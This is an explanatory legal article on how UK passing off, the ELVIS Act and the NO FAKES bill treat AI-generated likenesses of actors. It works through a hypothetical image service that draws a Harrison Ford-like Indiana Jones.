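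Performers have less legal protection against imitation in the United Kingdom, which has no general right of publicity. British copyright law gives them rights in recordings of their performances, but those rights don't cover new imitations. On 30 November 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors called for action against deepfakes in a letter from the performers' union Equity.

A famous actor's best claim is often passing off, which bars traders from misleading customers about who made or endorsed a product. Rihanna won such a case against the clothes shop Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph on it. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2015 because buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt.

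That test is difficult to meet when the likeness is used for a character. If a service licensed by the studio drew Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, with McKellen's face, McKellen would have to show that customers believed he had endorsed the service, not just that they recognised him. A clear statement that he was not involved could defeat the claim. Under the NO FAKES bill, recognition would be enough, and such a statement would not be a defence.

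### A licensed character with an unlicensed face

Suppose a studio licenses an image service to draw Indiana Jones, but the licence excludes Harrison Ford's likeness. The service tries to give the character an invented face. A user then types "Indiana Jones opens a tomb", gets a photorealistic picture and posts it on the service's public feed. In a survey, 70 out of 100 viewers think the man is Ford, who has not agreed to the use of his likeness.

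Under the ELVIS Act, the survey would be good evidence that the picture shows Ford's likeness. The studio's licence wouldn't be enough, because the act requires permission from the individual. The user made the picture public, but would be liable only if they knew Ford hadn't authorised it. Someone using an officially licensed service might reasonably assume that he had.

The service is in a worse position, because it knows it has no agreement with Ford. It could argue that it didn't know this particular picture looked like him, but that argument would fail once Ford complained and the service left the picture up. The rule on tools probably wouldn't apply, since the service can draw many other characters and people. Its remaining defence would be the First Amendment, and a court might then consider whether the use was transformative or apply a similar test.

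The NO FAKES bill would lead to a different result, although the picture would probably qualify as a digital replica. It is new and realistic, and most viewers recognised Ford, though the service could point to the 30 who didn't. The model was trained on pictures of him, so the resemblance is hardly coincidental, and he is too famous for the service to claim coincidence anyway.

But under the bill, the service would not be liable merely for offering the generator, so Ford would have to sue over the feed. If the feed counts as a platform for users' material, the service would become liable only if it received a valid notice and then failed to remove the picture promptly or follow the bill's other rules. If the service had chosen the picture for its own home page, it would be the publisher, and Ford would only need to show that the service knew what the picture was or had deliberately avoided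 finding out.

The service might want to run a celebrity detector on every picture before it reaches the feed, but its lawyers might worry that a record of matches would prove it knew a picture showed Ford's face. The bill partly addresses this by saying that voluntarily using a tool to remove content doesn't by itself establish knowledge of a particular violation. A service that saw a strong match for Ford and published the picture anyway would have much less protection.

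If Congress passed the bill, Ford could probably also sue under the ELVIS Act. The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except claims under state replica laws that already existed on 2 January 2025.
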